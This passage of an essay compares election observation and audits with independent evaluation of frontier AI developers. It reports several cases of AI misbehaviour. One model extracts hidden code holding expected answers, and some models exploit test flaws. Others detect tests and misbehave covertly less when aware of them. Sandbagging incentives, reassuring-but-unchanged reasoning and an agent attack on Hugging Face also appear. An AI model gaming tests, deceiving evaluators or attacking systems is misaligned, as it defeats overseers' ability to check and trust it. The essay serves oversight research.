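- They could review how the developer responded to trouble, using a log of what it saw and what it changed.

The last review deals with a problem that even honest developers may create. Suppose researchers notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds they may have trained the model to write reassuring text without changing what it does. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would read the reassuring text without knowing how it got there.

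Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. These reviews would also miss any scheming that nobody could recognise at any stage. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them. Still, evaluators can review training as it happens, whereas tests of a finished model can delay its release. Apollo thinks a plausible benefit is enough to justify the reviews, which seems reasonable for checkpoint tests because they expose little of the developer's data. OpenAI's November agreements, which include checkpoints and training data, are a first trial of the idea.

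### Why access may not settle the question

Even an evaluator with excellent access may find that the company has little evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of how well it could work alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

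The six embedded staff had a related difficulty in the autumn, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Irene Solaiman,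 head of policy at Hugging Face, has likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

This is a good reason not to treat access as a seal of approval, but it does not justify delaying access, because researchers are unlikely to develop better methods without seeing the systems they need to measure. Apollo describes the same difficulty from the developers' side. Developers hesitate to open their training runs to outsiders who lack experience examining them, but outsiders cannot get that experience without access.

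### Keeping secrets while letting evaluators in

Developers' main objection is that every outsider with deep access could leak valuable or dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues take this objection seriously. Someone who knows how a developer's classifiers work may know how to get past them, and a helpful-only model could assist a criminal. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR did when it assessed four competitors in a single month, may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

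Evaluators are targets for hackers too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

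A secret is easier to protect when an outsider would need to take a lot of it. Apollo distinguishes between diffuse information, which is valuable only in bulk, and concentrated information, which a person could pass on in a few sentences. Training data and large collections of model reasoning are diffuse, so a developer can let evaluators study them on its own computers and limit how much data they copy off. A new training method is concentrated, and technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering it and telling others.

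Other industries already use many of the physical and legal safeguards. Auditors read documents in secure rooms and use temporary accounts that log every file they open. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only some members of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise the material for the auditors. A developer could also begin by giving access to an old training run, or to the data from a short stretch in which a model's behaviour changed sharply. Such arrangements take up staff time, which is a burden for teams rushing to release a model.

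With suitable software, evaluators can test a model without getting a copy of it. They send instructions through an interface that runs the test on the developer's machines and returns only the permitted results. This protects the weights, but the developer may see the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators need privacy too, because results mean much less if the developer has seen the questions in advance.

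Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. An enclave is a sealed area of computer hardware whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The developer would put in the encrypted model, the evaluator would put in the encrypted tests, and only the agreed results would come out. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Such a proof could tie a test result to one exact set of weights, which would help show that the developer had not swapped the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look to technical safeguards to make deeper remote evaluations possible. But Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

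Technical protection works best for weights, tests and bulk data. For training methods and other secrets that can be revealed in a few words, developers rely mostly on non-disclosure agreements, which ODIHR forbids its observers to sign. An evaluator that followed ODIHR's rule would probably learn very little about how a frontier developer trains its models.

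## Checking a result without inspecting the machine

Outsiders can check an election result without reading the counting software, as long as the votes also exist in a form the software cannot alter. If voters mark paper ballots and a scanner miscounts them, a hand count will give a different total, and people will know the scanner's total is wrong even if no one ever finds the fault.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST, the US standards agency, named this property software independence in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). A voting system is software independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot change the outcome without leaving some way to detect the change. The software may contain any number of faults, as long as evidence from outside it would expose a wrong result.

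### A record that the machine does not control

In the published version of the paper, Rivest (2008) suggests a thought experiment for applying the definition, in which someone can secretly replace every program in the voting system. If that person could change the winner without fear of discovery, the system depends on its software. A touch-screen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails this test, because a recount would read the same memory again. Scanned paper ballots pass, as do machines that print each vote on a slip for the voter to check, although some voters never look at the slip. Other systems use cryptography to give voters a coded receipt that lets them check the record of their vote without revealing their choice to anyone else.

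Rivest thinks it is effectively impossible, on election budgets, to show that complex voting software has no faults that matter. He advises, "Verify the election results, not the voting system." If he is right, observers who don't see the source code lose less than it might seem.

Someone still has to examine the second record. Rivest and Virza's *Software Independence Revisited* borrows a formula from the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner: "evidence = auditability + auditing". Paper ballots make a count auditable, but they are not evidence for the result until someone audits them.

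The ballots counted must also be the ones voters cast. If someone swapped the ballot boxes overnight, a hand count would just tally the substitutes. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, therefore want officials to show first that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Otherwise, they warn, the audit "might be mere theater".

### Estimating the result from a sample of polling stations

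Parallel vote tabulation, also called a quick count, checks the national result against the results that individual polling stations post or hand out. The organisers draw a random sample of stations and send an observer to each. Each observer watches the voting and the count, then reports the station's official figures. The organisers use these figures to estimate the national result and compare their estimate with the result the authorities announce.

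The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the number of stations in the sample and on how much stations differ from one another. If s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across stations, and n is the number of stations in the sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × s / √n.

If a candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of 15 points across polling stations, a random sample of 1,500 stations gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 15 / √1,500, or about 0.8 points either way. This treats all stations as the same size, and real estimates have to adjust for the differences. The total number of stations in the country hardly affects the margin. Halving it takes four times as many observers.

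The error on one candidate's lead over another is roughly twice the error on either candidate's share, because a vote that moves from one to the other changes the lead by two. A sample of 1,500 stations therefore could not confirm or refute an announced lead of one point, but it could easily show that an announced lead of ten points was false if the true result was a tie.

The formula also assumes that the sample stays random. If observers cannot reach remote villages, or officials throw them out of the stations where the cheating happens, the estimate may be wrong by far more than the stated margin. The Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors (GNDEM) requires its members to endorse a declaration that addresses this problem. Under the declaration, a group should consider whether it has enough reliable reports before it releases an estimate, and it should publish details of its sample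 and margin of error.

A quick count checks how votes are added up between the polling station and the capital, the stage in dispute in Kenya in 2017. If someone stuffed a ballot box before the count, the station's figures and the quick count's estimate would both include the false votes.

### Counting a few ballots by hand

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence for the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early if the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10 per cent, a wrong outcome has at least a 90 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count, whatever caused the error.

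In the simpler version, called ballot polling, auditors look only at the votes on the ballots they draw. Lindeman and Stark give the example of a candidate who reportedly won 60 per cent. The auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot that shows a vote for the winner, and by 0.82 for each valid vote for anyone else. The running number measures how much better the sample fits a winner with 59 per cent than a tie. If it passes 9.9, the audit stops and the result stands. If it drops below 0.011, officials count all the ballots. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would end the audit, though on average it takes about 120 ballots.

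A comparison audit needs fewer ballots because it also uses the machine's reading of each one. Suppose the machine count gives the winner a lead of 10 per cent of the ballots cast. If the runner-up really tied or won, the machine must have misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots, because reading a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner shifts the lead by two votes and any other error shifts it by less. The chance that n random ballots include no misread ballot is then at most 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 10 per cent at 45 ballots.

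Lindeman and Stark use a slightly more cautious rule that also allows for discrepancies. At a 10 per cent risk limit, auditors who find no discrepancies can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a fraction of all ballots cast. For a lead of 10 per cent, that is 48 ballots. Tightening the risk limit to 5 per cent raises the figure to about 6.2/m, or 63 ballots. If the machine counted a ballot for the winner but the ballot shows a vote for a loser, the auditors must check 70 more at the 10 per cent risk limit, because a working machine should almost never make that mistake.

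The table gives the number of ballots needed at a 10 per cent risk limit when the reported result is right. The comparison figures assume no discrepancies, and the ballot-polling figures are averages.

| Reported lead in a two-way race | Comparison audit | Ballot polling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 120 |
| 10 points | 48 | 480 |
| 4 points | 120 | 3,860 |

These numbers barely depend on how many people voted. Stark (2023) estimates that a comparison audit with a 5 per cent risk limit could check a presidential result in California with about 70 ballots, if the reported results are accurate. Older equipment often prevents this kind of audit. According to Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), legacy systems generally cannot export even the subtotals for batches of ballots in a usable form.

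Merced County in California solved this problem in 2011. Its machines could not produce a record of how they had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote a program to read the images. His totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winners. The auditors put his reading of every ballot online before the audit began, so that nobody could change it later. They then checked 198 randomly chosen ballots against it by hand. All 198 matched, so the audit confirmed his winners and therefore the official ones.

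The selection of ballots has to be as trustworthy as the count, because officials who could predict which ballots the auditors would pick could make sure those were in order. In Merced, each of the four people present supplied two digits of a starting number, and a public formula turned that number into the list of ballots. Anyone who knew the starting number could repeat the calculation, and one honest participant was enough to make the list unpredictable.

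### Venezuela, 2024

In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, people voted on a touch screen, checked a printed slip and put it in a box. When a station closed, its machine printed a results sheet on security paper. The sheet carried the signatures of the staff and the party agents, who watch on behalf of their parties. The machine then sent the figures to Caracas and printed copies for the agents. After the polls closed, staff also drew more than half of the machines by lot, and for each of those they had to open the box and count the slips in public.

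Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2 per cent to 44.2. It gave no figures for individual polling stations, and said that a cyberattack had stopped it from putting them on its website. By 2 August it had released only two bulletins of national totals, according to *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024) by MOE, a Colombian observer group.

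Even the totals were suspicious. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) points out that the council called Maduro's lead of 704,114 votes irreversible when, by its own later figures, about 2.3 million votes remained to be counted. The first bulletin gave 5,150,092 votes to Maduro, 4,445,978 to González and 462,704 to the others. Multiplying their sum by 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 per cent and rounding to whole votes produces exactly these numbers. Real counts would almost never match percentages with one decimal place so exactly. Someone may have innocently calculated the vote counts from rounded percentages, but nobody could check this without figures from individual polling stations.

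The opposition's agents and volunteers photographed the results sheets, and by 1 August it had published sheets from 24,533 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7 per cent. On these sheets González had 67.1 per cent of the vote and Maduro 30.4 per cent.

The stations with published sheets were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error did not apply. The Carter Center instead assumed that every registered voter at the remaining stations had voted for Maduro. González led by 3,915,001 votes on the published sheets, and the remaining stations had only 3,576,544 registered voters, so under that assumption he would still have won by 50.2 per cent to 47.8.

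The government said that the opposition had forged the sheets, but offered no evidence. The Carter Center compared the opposition's typed figures with the photographs for 100 random stations and found no discrepancies. A clean sample of that size is consistent with errors at up to about 3 per cent of stations, far too few to matter with such a lead. The Center also examined some original sheets, which had the right paper, signatures and security codes. The photographs varied in quality and format, as one would expect if thousands of people had taken them on their own phones.

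The Center's report judged the election undemocratic and referred to "the apparent falsification of the outcome". CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election* reports that one of the Center's experts later told the Organization of American States that the voting system had worked and that the ruling party and others "know the truth". The Center's 17-person mission visited 68 polling stations and watched the closing at seven stations, so it could not have established this from its own observations.

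Reading the software would not have exposed the false result, because the machines seem to have counted correctly and the announced totals did not match what they printed. Ten Venezuelan academics, chosen to represent both the government and the opposition, had examined the voting system's code line by line over six weeks in 2021, and a similar team checked the changes before the 2024 vote. These inspections still helped, because they gave people good reason to trust the printed sheets.

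The council cancelled three post-election audits. One would have compared the results stored in a sample of machines with the printed sheets, the paper slips and the central figures. Venezuela's supreme court then upheld Maduro's victory after a review that excluded opposition and independent observers.

Despite the evidence, Maduro stayed in power until the US military intervention of January 2026, and that July he was in jail in New York, according to Singer's *From the 2024 election fraud to a new negotiation* (2026). Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) found that the council had still not published the results two years after the vote. Diaz's *Elías Jaua admite que "no se pudieron explicar ni argumentar" los resultados* (2026) reports that Jaua, a former vice-president, admitted in November 2026 that the council had been unable to justify the results.

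### Why rivals should hold copies

Party agents are openly biased, which is an advantage when they collect evidence. The losing side's agents have a strong incentive to keep an accurate sheet that shows their candidate ahead, and the winning side's agents can produce their own copy if a rival alters one. Maduro's party was entitled to the same sheets as the opposition and could have published them to answer the charge of fraud, but it never did.

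The timing of the copies also matters. The agents in Venezuela had their sheets on election night, mostly before the council announced any result. To make the sheets match the announced result afterwards, the government would have had to recover or discredit copies held by people in thousands of places.

Citizen observers are residents of the country who watch an election without supporting any side. The GNDEM declaration treats their work as separate from scrutiny by parties and candidates, and bars anyone with a political conflict of interest. Citizen groups can have enough observers to run a large quick count. ODIHR's mission in Armenia, by comparison, watched the count at 158 stations. Even if those had been a random sample, the formula above would give a margin of error of about 2.3 points, three times that of a citizen group with 1,500 observers. Citizen groups can also produce an estimate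 when the opposition is too weak or disorganised to collect its own sheets.

Governments know how useful these witnesses are. Venezuela limited citizen observers to 600 for more than 30,000 polling stations and required them to get approval before publishing reports. It also required party agents, for the first time, to be registered voters at the station where they worked, which made it harder for the opposition to cover areas loyal to Maduro. Some agents said officials kept them out or refused to give them a copy.

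### Why a sample of behaviour proves less

Election audits can use small samples because only common errors can change the winner. With a 10 per cent lead, errors of the worst kind have to affect at least one ballot in 20. An AI model might do serious harm by misbehaving once in a million tasks. If a model shows some behaviour at a rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

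1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 100 |

Running three million trials may be feasible if each is a short question, but it is much less feasible if each is a task that takes an agent hours and someone has to check what it did. If the behaviour never appeared in three million trials, that would show only that its rate is probably below one in a million, not that it never happens.

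Election auditors have to take the ballots as they are, but evaluators can search for the instructions and situations most likely to bring out bad behaviour. A good search may find in a few hundred attempts what random testing would miss in a million. If the search finds nothing, though, evaluators can no longer use the formula to work out how rare the behaviour is, because they may have searched in the wrong places or given up too soon. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tried.

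The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Election auditors sample the disputed ballots, but an evaluator who tests a model before its release must guess how people will use it. The model's performance depends heavily on the tools, memory and instructions that surround it, which OpenAI calls the harness. A model may fail a long task in one harness and finish it in another that lets it retry failed steps.

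The model may also detect that it is being tested. Rivest described the same weakness in parallel testing, in which officials check voting machines by casting test votes on them, sometimes during the election itself. A person casting test votes could secretly signal malicious software to act normally. An AI model may detect a test without such a signal, because the task may look like something nobody would really ask for.

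By spring 2026, several leading models had speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they added such passages. Models can also notice a test without writing it down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for written awareness.

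Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model showed at least moderate signs of test awareness in 52 per cent of the samples, yet answered almost everything correctly. OpenAI reported both findings and cautioned against reading too much into the correct answers. Apollo has an interest in the subject, since it argues that evaluators need deeper access, but the experiment on o3 is good evidence that awareness can affect results.

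Behavioural tests, like paperless voting machines, therefore rely on evidence from the system under examination. A model disposed to mislead its evaluators could influence that evidence.

### What could serve as a second record for AI

An AI model's safety can't be checked against a correct total, as a vote count can, so evaluators would have to use a second record for narrower questions. It might show, for example, whether a company ran the tests it reported or what its agents did on a particular night.

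Evaluators could start with developers' own logs, because companies already record much of what their models do. To make tampering detectable, the company can put a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The company could still rewrite the entire log undetected unless it had regularly given outsiders the latest fingerprint. The fingerprints wouldn't let outsiders read the log, but in a later dispute the company would have to produce a log that matched them.

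A match would confirm that nobody had changed the entries since the company handed over the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete. The developer's own software writes them, and an AI agent might find a way to act unrecorded. Auditors guard against missing ballots by comparing the number in the boxes with the number in the results. Evaluators might similarly compare a company's logs with its cloud provider's bills. If the company had paid for far more computing than its logs could account for, evaluators would have reason to ask what else it had been running. This check would be weaker for companies that own their data centres, although the electricity supplier would still have a record of how much power they used.

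Reliable logs would also let evaluators sample real work the model has already done, much as election auditors sample ballots. Evaluators would not have to imitate real use, and the tasks would contain fewer cues that the model was being tested. Evaluators would still probably miss very rare behaviour, and customers' privacy would prevent them from seeing some of the records.

Another check is to have a second evaluator repeat the company's tests. If the scores are similar, the company probably did not invent its own. The company has to report the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, or nobody can repeat the test properly. Repeating a test can also reproduce a mistake. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then lowered the figure to about six after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the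 tests. Anyone who reran those tests without reading the transcripts would have got the higher figure again. And if the model recognises the test both times, matching scores are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Repeating the training would test whether the data and methods that a company describes really produced its model. A full repeat of a frontier training run would cost far too much, but an evaluator could take two saved versions of the model and repeat the short stretch of training between them. Large training runs rarely give exactly the same numbers twice, so the evaluator would have to decide how much difference to accept. A match would be good evidence about that stretch of training, but not about whether the resulting model was safe.

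Incident reports are most valuable when they come from people outside the company. Hugging Face presumably had its own server records of the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and OpenAI could not have edited them. Customers also keep copies of what a model told them or did to their files. One well-documented case disproves a claim that something never happens. A lack of reports proves much less, because victims may not notice the harm or may not know that an AI system caused it. Calculating a reliable incident rate from reports also requires knowing how often people used the model without trouble.

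Employees can describe things that no log contains, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting or a test that the team reran because it disliked the first result. Their memories may be wrong, and a resentful employee may exaggerate, so evaluators should question several people separately and compare their accounts with the documents. Employees are also in a weaker position than party agents. An agent's party wants the evidence to come out, while an employee's salary, shares and future references may depend on the company being examined.

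Competitors come closer to the party agents' role, since a rival can test a released model and gain by publishing its faults. But no developer lets its competitors observe inside its offices. Embedded evaluators could hold copies of the evidence on the public's behalf, though the present arrangements may not allow it. Venezuela's party agents could take their tally sheets home, whereas the METR team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment, so most of its evidence presumably stays behind when the team leaves.

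## Publishing findings: statements, non-disclosure agreements and redactions

An election observation mission normally publishes a preliminary statement within a day or two of the vote and a final report with recommendations weeks or months later. The Declaration of Principles calls for both. Missions give copies to the election authorities, who have no right to approve or change the text. The authorities would also find it hard to stop publication, because the observers take their notes and forms home and can publish from Warsaw or Brussels.

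### Why observers report before the count is over

A mission's core team can write much of the preliminary statement before election day, since by then it has spent weeks following the campaign, the media and the courts. Overnight it adds the figures from the polling stations. The team hurries because losing candidates decide within hours whether to accept the result, and less careful missions may already have praised the vote. If the mission published only a thorough report two months later, it would come too late to influence the candidates' decisions.

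Journalists usually want to know whether the election was "free and fair". ODIHR and the European Union avoid the phrase because an election can be good in some respects and bad in others. In Armenia, voters had a real choice, but public television favoured the ruling party. No treaty specifies how much television bias makes an election unfair, so a mission that answered yes or no would be applying its own threshold. The answer would also sound like certification, which observers have no authority to give. ODIHR and EU missions therefore compare each part of the election with the country's laws and its international commitments. Other organisations still use parts of the phrase. Two days after Zimbabwe voted in 2013, the Southern African Development Community's mission called the election "free and peaceful" but said it was too early to call it fair.

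An early statement may be wrong about parts of the process that are still under way. In Kenya in 2017, observer missions praised the conduct of an election that the Supreme Court annulled three weeks later.

Early suspicion can do as much damage as early praise. In Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019, Evo Morales needed a lead of ten points to avoid a second round. Officials stopped publishing the preliminary count at about 84 per cent, when his lead was just under eight points. When they resumed the next day, it was just over ten. That night the Organization of American States' mission expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change. Protests spread, and Morales resigned on 10 November after the head of the armed forces urged him to go. The political scientists Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later showed that votes counted late tended to favour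 Morales, which could explain the shift without fraud. The OAS had found other irregularities, so this analysis does not clear the election as a whole, but the mission had voiced its suspicion before ruling out an innocent explanation for the shift.

AI evaluators publish late more often than early. METR did not publish its view of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 until 5 November.

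### A report that needed the company's approval

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, the kind of contract that ODIHR tells its observers not to sign. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. In return, OpenAI supplied the model and a version it called "railfree", along with the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

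METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review was only a check for confidential material. METR wrote that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

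That right could easily have mattered. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been confidential and alarming, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion it drew from them.

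Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused its position, but a veto makes a series of reports harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators find serious danger in 20 of 100 models and companies block half of those reports. Readers will see ten alarming reports out of 90, or 11 per cent, and will not know that any are missing. If evaluators may at least announce that a company has blocked a report, readers can allow for the missing ten.

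### METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

METR had this right to disclose in a far larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The rate of speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It used free model credit from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. The access exceeded METR's expectations (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did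 not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

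| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

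METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

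### What Anthropic removed, and what METR could disclose

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Near the top of the report, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

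The index scores alone are consistent with the pace of progress having barely increased or nearly tripled. METR settled on a figure of about two partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version.

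The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Outsiders can roughly test the claim about speed, but they have very little information for testing the claim about the cause.

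Midway through the study, Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Cancelling a check can hide more than redacting its result, because even the evaluator never learns the answer. METR did tell readers about the cancellation.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. Election observers run a similar risk when they criticise a host, but the host cannot remove evidence from their report before publication.

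On the same day and under the same redaction terms, METR published its review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

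Anthropic let METR publish this comparison, which made the company's public wording look evasive. In May, METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, including the sample size and wording of the staff survey behind it. These cases are decent evidence that Anthropic has not used its control over METR's reports simply to suppress criticism. In September, Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control. METR was free to state its own verdict, but Anthropic still had editorial control over the evidence METR published.

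### The case for publishing evidence

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could use the evidence to reach their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement.

Part of the argument is that developers can't agree on safety standards unless they know one another's methods in enough detail to copy and test them. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately for social and legal reasons, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which are usually too vague to be much use. Scientists outside the industry know even less. Cotra wants them involved because they would probably balance safety and speed differently, since a catastrophe would harm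 them too but they have less to gain than employees from faster progress.

Publishing evidence also lets others judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends three months inside a company and publishes only one sentence about risk, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or superficial. When the evidence and methods are public, a company gains much less from hiring a lenient evaluator. Similarly, the strength of the Venezuelan tally sheets in 2024 was that people who distrusted the opposition and had never heard of the Carter Center could add up the figures themselves.

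Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR explained its methods but left out its code and the prompts it had given to the AI that read the transcripts. Election observers also withhold some information, such as the names of officials who spoke to them in confidence.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The concern about speed is a better argument than ordinary trade secrecy, because it gives anyone who thinks AI companies are already moving too fast a reason to hesitate before publishing such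 details.

The argument is also convenient for a company with competitors. Good evidence about why research has accelerated will nearly always hint at how to accelerate it, so the same reason could justify redacting almost anything useful on the subject. Anthropic alone decided what to redact for this reason. Rivals would learn much more from a description of a new training method than from hearing that some internal measure had doubled. Without seeing the redacted text, outsiders can't tell how many redactions withheld information of the less revealing kind.

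Keeping findings from rivals conflicts with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another. The conflict is milder for safety methods, because the public benefits when competitors copy a developer's better way of catching misbehaving agents. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to share safely, so Anthropic probably had stronger reasons to redact here than it would have in a study of its monitoring.

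Anthropic also cites the risk that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. The clearest examples are instructions for bypassing a safeguard and descriptions of unfixed gaps in the company's monitoring. Few people would want an evaluator to publish those, but an evaluator can normally state how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it.

Companies may also have reason to withhold records to protect customers' privacy. A transcript of an agent's work may contain a client's unreleased code or a patient's history, and deleting the names may not disguise the source. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for employee-level access but makes an exception for customers' data. Evaluators can often publish totals instead of examples, so privacy should seldom require them to remove the main evidence for a conclusion about risk.

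### Publishing a list of what is missing

METR and Anthropic had a more open arrangement for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued in its report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. It gave METR the text before and after redaction and asked it to comment publicly on four points: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

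METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred in the text. They mostly concerned training methods, the filtering of training data and differences between models. METR thought the balance reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how its recent models differed in ability. Anthropic added some details to the public version. Readers could not see the redacted text, but they had METR's independent opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

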